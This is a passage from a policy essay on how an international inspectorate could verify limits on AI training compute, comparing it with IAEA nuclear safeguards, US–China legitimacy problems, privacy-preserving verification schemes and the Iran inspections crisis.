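Taking account of the type of agreement would require less judgement than it does in nuclear safeguards if every party joined the reference agreement on the same terms, because there would be no equivalent of the division between comprehensive, voluntary and item-specific agreements. No state would have a previous conclusion to draw on at first. Even once states had them, it would be safer not to reduce inspections on the basis of these conclusions for several years, because if an early conclusion were mistaken, having fewer inspections would make the next mistake about that state harder to notice.

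The hardware side of technical capability would be easier to judge, because inspectors can count chips and calculate how fast they work. Estimating how good a country's engineers are would be much harder. If Norland's engineers have found a method that needs only a third of the computing, inspectors need eight random visits a year instead of two for a 90 per cent chance of catching a run on 10,000 H100s. An analyst would have to infer this from Norland's publications, recruitment and released models, and might easily be wrong. Berdennikov's complaint about vagueness would be stronger for AI than it was for nuclear technology, since almost any advance in software could count as a related capability.

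Inspectors could assess a state's accounting system by randomly checking serial numbers to see how accurate the national register is. Over time, this would need less judgement than comparing national inspection practices does. However, the best technical staff may work for the companies that own the chips, and the national regulator may depend on those companies for its data. If the government owns the largest cloud company, inspectors would also have to decide whether the regulator's checks are independent of the operator. Nuclear inspectors face this problem at state-owned plants, but they can make their own measurements, and an AI inspectorate should have the same right.

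The ability to use certain measures is the most factual of the six factors, since a power meter with a secure data link, for example, either works at a site or does not. Disputes would arise when a government said that a measure was impossible and inspectors suspected that the government just didn't want it. Norland might say that its older chips cannot keep tamper-proof records. Engineers could test that claim on a few of the chips, so this factor would usually need less judgement than most of the others.

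Assessing a state's cooperation would require more judgement, mainly because private companies hold most of the evidence. Computers could record when each declaration arrived and how long inspectors waited at the gate, but inspectors would still have to judge the government's part in any delay. If a company delayed a visit for three weeks to protect a trade secret, that would be weak evidence about the state if its government had pressed the company to open the site, but strong evidence if the government had quietly asked for the delay. Formal ownership would not settle whether the state was responsible, because a private company with large military contracts may be closer to its government than a state-owned company that mostly rents out servers.

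Using past experience to adjust inspections would also take more judgement in the early years. Nuclear inspectors have decades of records on what normally goes wrong at a reactor, but nobody yet knows how many chips go missing from an honestly kept register in a year, or how often power readings and usage records disagree for innocent reasons. If Norland had 40 unexplained discrepancies in the first year and its neighbour had ten, the inspectorate could not tell whether 40 was alarming or ordinary. It could treat the first two years as a trial, publish the typical rates, and only then adjust inspections based on past experience. Machine-made records would make that experience easier to use, because every country's discrepancies would be in the same format.

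None of the six factors covers the purpose of a particular calculation, which may be the hardest thing to judge. In an AI agreement, that judgement would affect both how often inspectors return and what they conclude.

### Equal compute, different records of cooperation

Norland and Sudland, another invented state, each have one data centre with 100,000 H100s, and the two sites are identical. Norland submits its declarations on time, issues visas to inspectors within days and once cleared up a discrepancy in two weeks. Sudland's declarations arrive two months late, it has rejected four inspectors, and it took five months to explain a similar discrepancy. The inspectorate can make a total of 20 visits a year to the two sites.

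A forbidden run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on all the chips at either site would take 29 days. If the visits come on random dates, and inspectors recognise a run only while it is under way, the chances of catching it are:

| Division of visits | Norland | Sudland |
|---|---|---|
| 10 each | 56% | 56% |
| 5 to Norland, 15 to Sudland | 34% | 71% |

The unequal division catches more violations on average only if Sudland is more than about one and a half times as likely to cheat as Norland. The record may not justify believing this, because late declarations are common in countries with small or disorganised ministries. A government planning a secret training run would also have good reason to keep its paperwork perfect. If punctual countries receive fewer inspections, that government could easily reduce its own by filing on time.

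Cooperation is a better reason to reduce visits when it gives inspectors better evidence. Suppose Norland lets inspectors install usage recorders that have an 85 per cent chance of revealing the run. Together with five visits a year, the recorders bring the chance of detection to 90 per cent, provided that the recorders and the visits fail independently. Sudland refuses the recorders, saying they would expose military work, so inspectors need 28 visits a year to reach 90 per cent there. The inspectorate can set that number without deciding whether Sudland's explanation is honest. If Sudland accepts the recorders next year, it also gets five visits, even if its declarations are still late.

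The IAEA already does something like this. If a state lets plant operators put the agency's electronic seals on shipments, inspectors may do less work on site. The seals are useful whatever the agency thinks of the government. Sudland's slow answers should still have consequences, because inspectors may need extra visits to resolve the question it has left open. But slow answers would be a poor reason to inspect Sudland more heavily in general.

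A points system would still require judgement, because someone has to choose the weights. Suppose instead that Sudland sent four declarations late and rejected one inspector, while Norland sent everything on time and rejected two. If a late declaration counts for one point and a rejection for five, Norland has the worse record, by ten points to nine. Reducing a rejection to two points gives Sudland the worse record, by six to four. Once the weights are public, each government can also work out which kind of obstruction is penalised least.

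### Fixed quotas, random selection and tailored visits

Suppose states declare 300 large data centres, and the inspectorate can visit 60 of them a year. Chips have been missing from one site all year, and a visit would reveal this. Suppose that, when the analysts' ranking is useful, that site is among their 30 most suspicious half the time and among their 60 most suspicious 60 per cent of the time.

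| How the inspectorate chooses | Useful ranking | Ranking no better than chance | Violator knows the method and avoids attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rota, each site every five years | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Random selection | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Analysts choose all 60 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Analysts choose 30, the rest random | 56% | 20% | 11% |

A published rota treats every site equally, but after each visit a state knows it has more than four years until the next one. Letting analysts choose every site works best if their ranking is good, but fails completely against a state that can keep its site from ranking high enough to be inspected. Choosing half the sites at random lowers the chance of detection by only four percentage points when the ranking is useful, and no state can be sure of avoiding inspection.

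Random selection also makes a visit less insulting, because a visit implies no suspicion if the inspectorate draws the site by lot in front of representatives of both rival governments. The IAEA reported in 2014 that random inspections had covered more of the material at plants handling powders and liquids and had strengthened deterrence. For an AI agreement, a mixture like the one in the last row looks better than either the old Criteria or full discretion, especially in the first years, when nobody knows how good the analysts are.

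Governments would still have to agree on the number of visits. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States was asking for seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so some visits were necessary, but each one was also an opportunity for spying. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, not a technical result. The two sides also disagreed about other issues, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

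The value of the Soviet offer of three inspections a year, or the American demand for seven, depended on how many tremors looked suspicious. If a country had 50 suspicious tremors a year and one was a secret test, three random inspections would have had a 6 per cent chance of finding it and seven would have had a 14 per cent chance. If better seismographs had cut the suspicious tremors to ten, three inspections would have had a 30 per cent chance, more than twice that of seven inspections with the poorer instruments. A quota of visits to suspected data centres would have the same weakness, because its value would depend on the quality of satellite images and trade records, which may improve or deteriorate after governments sign.

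Negotiators could instead agree on the chance of detection they want and let the inspectorate work out the number of visits. That number could then fall as the evidence improved, but choosing the target would be just as political. For the data centre in Sudland without recorders, lowering the target from 90 to 50 per cent would cut visits from 28 a year to nine.

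## Legitimacy when the inspected states are the most powerful

Governments could reject an AI inspectorate's conclusion about Norland even if the inspectorate chose its visits well and the conclusion was right. A conclusion is accurate if it matches what Norland did, and legitimate if governments, including Norland's, accept the inspectorate's right to judge even when they dislike the result. Better instruments make conclusions more accurate, but legitimacy depends more on where the evidence comes from, who has to accept inspections and who controls the inspectors.

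Governments can reject an accurate conclusion. In 2011 the IAEA reported that the building Israel had bombed in Syria was "very likely a nuclear reactor". *Iran on the Boil in the IAEA Boardroom* (Hibbs 2020) recounts that Russia and China opposed referring the case to the UN Security Council. Russia's ambassador, Mikhail Ulyanov, later called the IAEA's wording shameful and argued that professionals have three options: guilty, innocent, or still investigating. Syria's new authorities have since led inspectors to the reactor's remains. Ulyanov's rule would make reports less informative, because the agency would have to use the same words whether it was 50 or 90 per cent sure.

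### Evidence from unnamed sources

Many of Russia's objections to the state-level concept were about information from third parties. Berdennikov pointed out in 2014 that the third parties could be organisations or private individuals as well as governments. He saw nothing in the IAEA's report that guaranteed their information was accurate or authentic. He warned that interested parties invent allegations to put pressure on a state. Intelligence services might also use inspectors to check what their own agents had told them.

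He wanted the Secretariat to disclose the origin of any information it used, apart from the results of its own inspections, and to defend the information's credibility in an open discussion at the Board. Third parties would have to submit their information officially and openly, and an accused state could then answer in public. By his account, the Secretariat held that its own staff should analyze the information and decide what to use. It did not promise to reveal who had supplied the information, even when it raised the matter with the accused state.

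Disclosing evidence can endanger its source. Suppose an engineer reports that Norland installed chillers in a disused factory on 3 March, and only eight people knew the date. If the inspectorate reveals the date, Norland has eight suspects. Governments with sources like this would soon stop sharing what they learned. But withholding evidence also harms the accused state. If the accusation depends on a satellite image with the wrong date, Norland may be able to prove the mistake, but only if it sees the image.

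An AI inspectorate could give Norland the substance of an accusation, such as the address and the suspected activity, and withhold any detail that would expose the source. It could use a tip to decide where to send inspectors, but not as the only basis for finding a violation.

The IAEA did something close to this in Iran. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from a site in Tehran. The IAEA used those documents to request access to a location in the city's suburbs, where its inspectors took six environmental samples in February 2019. The samples contained particles of processed uranium, although Iran had declared neither the material nor the location. The agency's case now rested on its own laboratory results, and Israel had announced where the documents came from.

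Russia objected anyway when the Board held an extraordinary meeting in November 2019. The United States and most Western governments supported the Secretariat's demand for an urgent explanation from Iran, and China urged the Secretariat to be impartial. Russia opposed the urgency and argued that the agency was singling Iran out, because other states also had open questions about the completeness of their declarations and none of them had prompted an extraordinary meeting. That would be a fair complaint if the agency had found similar evidence in those states. Hibbs thinks Russia acted both on principle and because it shared growing military and political interests with Iran. Independent confirmation may persuade undecided governments, but it won't persuade one that has other reasons to protect the accused state.

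An AI inspectorate would often lack such confirmation, because Norland could wipe its machines before inspectors arrived. Leaving a true accusation unproven is a serious drawback, but China and the United States would each be unlikely to accept a finding that relied on the other's intelligence reports alone.

### Inspecting the United States and China

Nuclear safeguards let the five recognised nuclear powers choose which sites to offer for inspection, but an AI agreement could not give its strongest members that choice. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at about 5 per cent. If these rough figures are right, an agreement that exempted the United States and China would cover only a tenth of that capacity.

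Subjecting American and Chinese data centres to the same visits as Norland's would largely remove the old grievance, raised by Joyner, that the nuclear powers would never accept such treatment themselves. Reciprocity would also discourage extreme demands, because a US government that wanted inspectors to enter any building in China at two hours' notice would have to admit them to any building in Texas on the same terms.

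An AI inspectorate might come to depend financially on the two states it most needed to judge. For 2025 to 2027, the United States is responsible for 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and China for 20 per cent. If the inspectorate used the same scale, either government could cause a crisis by withholding one year's payment. If contributions were proportional to computing capacity, the United States would pay three-quarters.

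The two countries also have some of the best satellites and intelligence services. The United States would probably make most of the accusations about Chinese sites, and China would probably make many of those about American sites. Either could stay silent about a violation by an ally, and a smaller state without satellites would have no way to know what had been withheld.

Enforcement would be weaker still. The IAEA Board can refer a state to the Security Council, but the United States and China both have a veto there, so an AI inspectorate would achieve nothing by referring either of them. In practice, if one violated the agreement, the penalty would be the other's withdrawal. The inspectorate would mainly serve each country by providing evidence good enough to justify staying or leaving.

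Smaller states could end up with duties under an agreement they had no say in. Washington and Beijing might agree privately on the threshold, the chips to cover and the rules for visits, then ask countries that host data centres to keep registers and report their tenants. Daley acknowledges that a real agreement would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services. That dependence gives those states some leverage, since a Southeast Asian host that refused to report a Chinese tenant could leave a large gap in the accounts. A host could reasonably ask for a seat on the governing board in return for its cooperation.

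The two powers may also know less about their own AI industries than their status suggests. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, reports that no US federal law requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main American testing centre has a yearly budget of $15 million, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. In China, several agencies share supervision of AI, and many of the best technical experts work at institutes that cannot compel a company to open its models or logs. An inspectorate that relied on either government's records would therefore often depend on what companies had chosen to report.

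### Who inspected whom, 1959–2015

Earlier treaties offer some evidence about which arrangements powerful states accept. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using an Uppsala University database. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for bilateral treaties. These institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

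The best-known bilateral case is the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked the trucks that left it. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors at a data centre's gate could detect the removal of thousands of chips, but not a forbidden training run inside.

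The paper infers that a multilateral AI treaty should have institutional inspectors, because hundreds of states cannot easily organise mutual inspections and would find a neutral body's findings harder to dismiss than another state's. The figures show a strong association between multilateral treaties and institutional inspectors, but the 99 mechanisms counted were not independent decisions, since each treaty had three on average. Many of the bilateral treaties also involved the same two governments. An AI agreement would fall between the bilateral and multilateral types, since it would need many members but its central bargain would be between two of them.

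National technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence) would be important in either case. At least two multilateral treaties have clauses to protect them, which negotiators could adapt for AI. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which had 22 original signatories, forbids both interference with these means and deliberate concealment. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, which has not entered into force, also forbids interference. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that forbid interference and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties. Their conclusion that similar protection in a multilateral AI treaty would be new overstates the difference.

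These clauses would benefit the United States and China most, because they have the most satellites to protect. The inspectorate could reduce the imbalance by buying commercial satellite images and giving every member the same analysis.

### Automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation whose main source of evidence would be a global monitoring network. The network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with any readings that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit sites routinely, at a member's request or when the data showed an anomaly. A large enough anomaly in computing would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation.

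Governments are reluctant to accuse a state with a powerful protector. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to request a challenge inspection of another, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments would be even more reluctant if the suspect were itself a great power. Few countries that depend on American security guarantees or Chinese trade would want to be the one to demand a search.

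Automatic triggers would still produce false alarms, and some countries would face far more of them than others. Suppose the 300 large data centres in the earlier example, each tested monthly, are distributed among countries in proportion to computing capacity.

| Location | Large data centres | False alarms a year at 1% | False alarms a year at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 225 | 27 | 2.7 |
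| China | 45 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| European Union | 15 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Elsewhere | 15 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

A false-alarm probability of 1 per cent would subject the United States to an unnecessary inspection about every two weeks. Its government could complain that inspectors were targeting it, even though the same rule applied to every site. Lowering the probability to 0.1 per cent would make the burden tolerable, but the test would miss more violations. If it originally detected 90 per cent of them and its errors followed a normal distribution, it would now detect only about 70 per cent.

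Governments would still have to make a political choice, but they would make it when they chose the trigger, before anyone knew whose data centre would activate it. That is easier than deciding whether to accuse China. Automatically requesting an explanation, and visiting only if the explanation was inadequate, would also reduce unnecessary visits.

### Access that exposes secrets

Powerful states have another reason to refuse inspections, even when they intend to comply. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that access good enough to reassure a rival can also show it where to strike in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access reveals enough about compliance without revealing too much else, and for many weapons no such level exists.

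Suppose inspectors who read a random half of a site's job records have a 50 per cent chance of noticing a forbidden training run, and those who read 90 per cent have a 90 per cent chance. Sudland will let foreign inspectors read at most 60 per cent, because reading more would reveal too much about its military. Norland and Sudland can agree if Norland believes a 50 per cent risk of detection is enough to deter Sudland, but not if it believes 90 per cent is necessary, even if Sudland has no wish to cheat.

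The fear of spying has a factual basis. In 1999 American newspapers revealed that US intelligence had used UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications.

Daley applies the argument to his hypothetical American–Chinese agreement on declaring training runs. A jointly governed secretariat would receive narrow, authenticated records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and ask for further access if something looked wrong. He thinks the familiar problems of verification would make each other worse. Better AI analysis would help inspectors detect violations, but it would also help them infer secrets from the same data. If governments restricted the data in response, more uncertainty would remain, and domestic opponents could use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks.

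With today's software, a power meter, for example, might show only that a site is busy. Inspectors might use better software to infer from the same readings that the site was training an unusually large model, and perhaps that an army had sharply increased its computing the week before an exercise. This would make the meter more useful to inspectors but also give the host state more reason to switch it off.

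Daley adds that mutual warning is attractive if neither side expects a small lead to last, because each then gains more from avoiding surprises than from hiding its progress. No instrument can ensure that condition, and a leader that expects its advantage to become permanent has little reason to let a rival watch.

### A data centre that reveals only compliance

The most direct technical reply is to detect violations without exposing secrets. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes how one party can run agreed code on its private data while the other sees only the result and proof that the first party used the right code and data. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, combines this with purpose-built hardware and a neutral data centre that the rival states build, maintain and guard together.

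A check under their scheme would work roughly like this:

1. Verification equipment at a company's data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes what the data were without revealing them.
2. Inspectors select some of the commitments, and the company sends the matching data in encrypted form to the neutral centre.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments, then test whether the work complied with the agreement.
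4. The inspectors receive the result of the test but never see the data.

The commitments could come from confidential-computing features that some AI chips already have, or from new devices on the network. Harack and colleagues prefer not to rely on new chip features, partly because outsiders cannot fully check an advanced chip's structure without destroying it. Separate devices can be simpler, and rival states could manufacture them together in older factories. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps that fingerprint the data on every cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world, so that auditors can later demand the data behind any fingerprint.

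Harack and colleagues made four pessimistic assumptions: developers can train models efficiently across many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties have to cover that work too. They still think states could verify rules for computing in data centres after five years of serious effort, though not today. They estimate that engineers might design, build and install the separate devices in as little as several months. That seems optimistic, because they also list unanswered questions about the difficulty, cost and time of deploying the network version at scale.

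For commercial secrets, the scheme is promising if governments set the questions in advance. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. If a company's model has between 100 billion and 10 trillion parameters, ten well-chosen questions about whether it is larger than a given size would narrow the number down to within about 10 billion. The agreement should list the permitted tests, and both sides should inspect the code that runs them. Some narrower tests could start sooner. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods and would also be commercially useful.

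The neutral centre would create a new danger, because companies would send it their most valuable models and a spy who broke in could steal from several at once. Hidden flaws in the centre's chips would be hard to find. If it bought 1,000 advanced chips and one was flawed, engineers who destroyed 300 at random to examine their structure would have a 30 per cent chance of finding the flaw. To reach 90 per cent, they would have to destroy 900. Older chips that both sides produced together would be safer but slower. Harack and colleagues call for a realistic plan for securing such a centre.

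Military computing would be harder to verify. Norland's codebreakers would have to send encrypted samples of their work to a building that a rival helps run. A government might accept that for a weather model but would almost certainly refuse for intercepted messages. Harack and colleagues suggest studying monitored data centres built in containers that an army could move to undisclosed locations. Inspectors would then have to trust the monitoring equipment without regularly seeing where it was.

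A small unmonitored allowance may be more practical. A thousand H100s would need almost eight years for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so exempting them for secret military work would add little risk if the threshold were that high. Under MIRI's proposed limit, however, they could complete a forbidden run in a month. Allies might also pool their allowances, so the exemption would have to require each group of chips to stay unconnected to the others.

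Harack and colleagues rely largely on satellites and intelligence to find undeclared sites, so even a perfect scheme would not end the dispute over unnamed sources.

### Iran after June 2025

Iran is the hardest recent test of whether inspections can survive a conflict between the inspected state and the agency's most powerful members. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel attacked Iran before they could go, and the United States later joined the attacks. The agency still did not know exactly where the plant was as of November 2026, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

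Iranian officials accused the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, of giving the attackers a pretext. State media also claimed that the agency had passed the names of nuclear scientists to Israel. The claims about the names remain unproven, and the attackers had little need for leaked information to find Iran's main plants, whose locations had been public for years. But the accusations gave Iran an argument, in line with Coe and Vaynman's work, that a country that opens its sites may be helping its enemies choose targets.

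Just before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At that enrichment, the stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month. But according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Grossi told reporters that by November 2026 the agency had been unable to track the stock for about 18 months.

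A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end hostilities and negotiate over the nuclear programme for 60 days. JNS's *Grossi* (2026) quotes its eighth clause, under which the two sides would agree on how to deal with the enriched uranium. At a minimum, Iran would dilute it on site "under the supervision of the IAEA". President Trump said this meant "100% inspection", which Iranian officials denied. Grossi argued that the agency could not supervise without inspecting.

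His reading makes technical sense, but the clause left the method to a later agreement, and inspectors still had no access to the main sites when the 60 days ran out in August. They visited the Bushehr power plant in September, the month the Board referred Iran to the Security Council. In October, Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Grossi had asked Iran at a Security Council meeting for immediate access, which he said Iran was legally obliged to give.

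Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that on 13 November the IAEA proposed gradual technical steps to bring inspectors back to Iran. The agency acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation but concluded that it could not rule out the diversion of declared material. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, insisted that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met.

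The Board meeting on 19 November brought no agreement. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

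Both sides agree that inspectors have been unable to enter most sites. They disagree about who is responsible, and the agency cannot settle that by measurement. Iran is reasonably concerned about inspectors' reports going to governments that have bombed the same buildings. But that concern does not explain why it cannot provide basic information about the Isfahan plant in some protected form, and Iran is still legally required to account for the uranium. The missing information does not show whether Iran has diverted anything.

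A similar gap under an AI agreement would be harder to make up for. When inspectors return to Iran, they can weigh the remaining uranium and try to reconstruct what happened to the rest. In 18 months without access, about 5,400 H100s could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and copies of the model could be anywhere by the time inspectors returned. An AI agreement should therefore specify what happens to monitoring after an attack. It could require remote instruments to keep running at undamaged sites, set a date for the first visits to damaged ones, and delay the release of precise locations to other members.

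Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* while the 2025 strikes were under way. He argues that such a body would need access to chip supply chains and large data centres, and credibility as a neutral judge of the facts. In his view, the IAEA largely had comparable access and credibility, and almost nobody doubted its main conclusions about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". He argues that an AI equivalent might be necessary, but that it could not decide what to do about a state that refused to follow the rules.

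Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. American and Israeli officials could agree about how much uranium Iran had enriched and still disagree about whether it had decided to build a bomb. In AI, inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres but not the top thousand, or fail to notice that a company had disabled an important safety feature. Such a change could take hours or less, leaving no time for diplomacy. He hopes AI auditors could help, though he admits nobody knows how well they would work.

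Later events support his central point but weaken his example. The IAEA may have had enough access in early 2025 to establish the main facts, but accurate findings did not prevent a war. Because of the war, the IAEA had lost that access by late 2026 and could no longer establish those facts.

### Who should run the inspections

Andersson Sundén and colleagues oppose making the IAEA responsible for verifying AI agreements. They propose a new organisation that would involve industry, as the chemical weapons inspectorate does, and rely on continuous monitoring, as the nuclear test-ban organisation does. Staffing could be its weakest point. They estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that could not match those salaries would probably borrow experts from the companies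 it inspected, most of which are American or Chinese. Barring inspectors from inspecting a former employer for several years would reduce the conflict of interest but also shrink the pool of experts.

Countries without frontier AI companies could supply some of the staff. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* makes this case for Australia, which has no leading laboratory to favour and no frontier programme that could use a rival's secrets. Australia hosts 21 monitoring facilities for the nuclear test ban, and its 160 data centres could serve as test sites for new instruments. The article concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. A mixed team that included people from countries close to China would be easier to accept than a team from any single country.

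Since the early 1990s, Brazil and Argentina have run a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear sites, while the IAEA also verifies both. The United States and China could similarly run a joint secretariat, with inspectors from other countries checking its work. But the example is less encouraging because Brazil and Argentina were already ending their rivalry when they set up their agency.

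Experts from the two powers have so far proposed much less. In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published recommendations from a long-running US–Chinese dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, these included red lines around nuclear command systems, human control over serious cyberattacks and a military hotline for AI incidents. None of these measures requires an international inspectorate, and neither government has publicly endorsed them. Even the hotline might go unanswered, since Chinese officials refused to take American calls during the 2023 dispute over a suspected spy balloon.

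Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the official dialogue as a negotiation over limits on AI, and describes even a joint crisis mechanism with agreed red lines as too ambitious for the dialogue's next phase. If that is right, the first joint work will probably be technical, such as testing network taps at a few civilian data centres in each country.

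A future inspectorate would also need rules to prevent its two largest members from blocking its work. A state should be able to reject a few individual inspectors, as under nuclear safeguards, but an unlimited right would let it reject every competent inspector. The inspectorate could also publish its technical findings without a vote and let its governing board decide only the consequences. China or the United States could then vote against penalties for an undeclared training run, but neither could stop the other members from learning that inspectors had found one.
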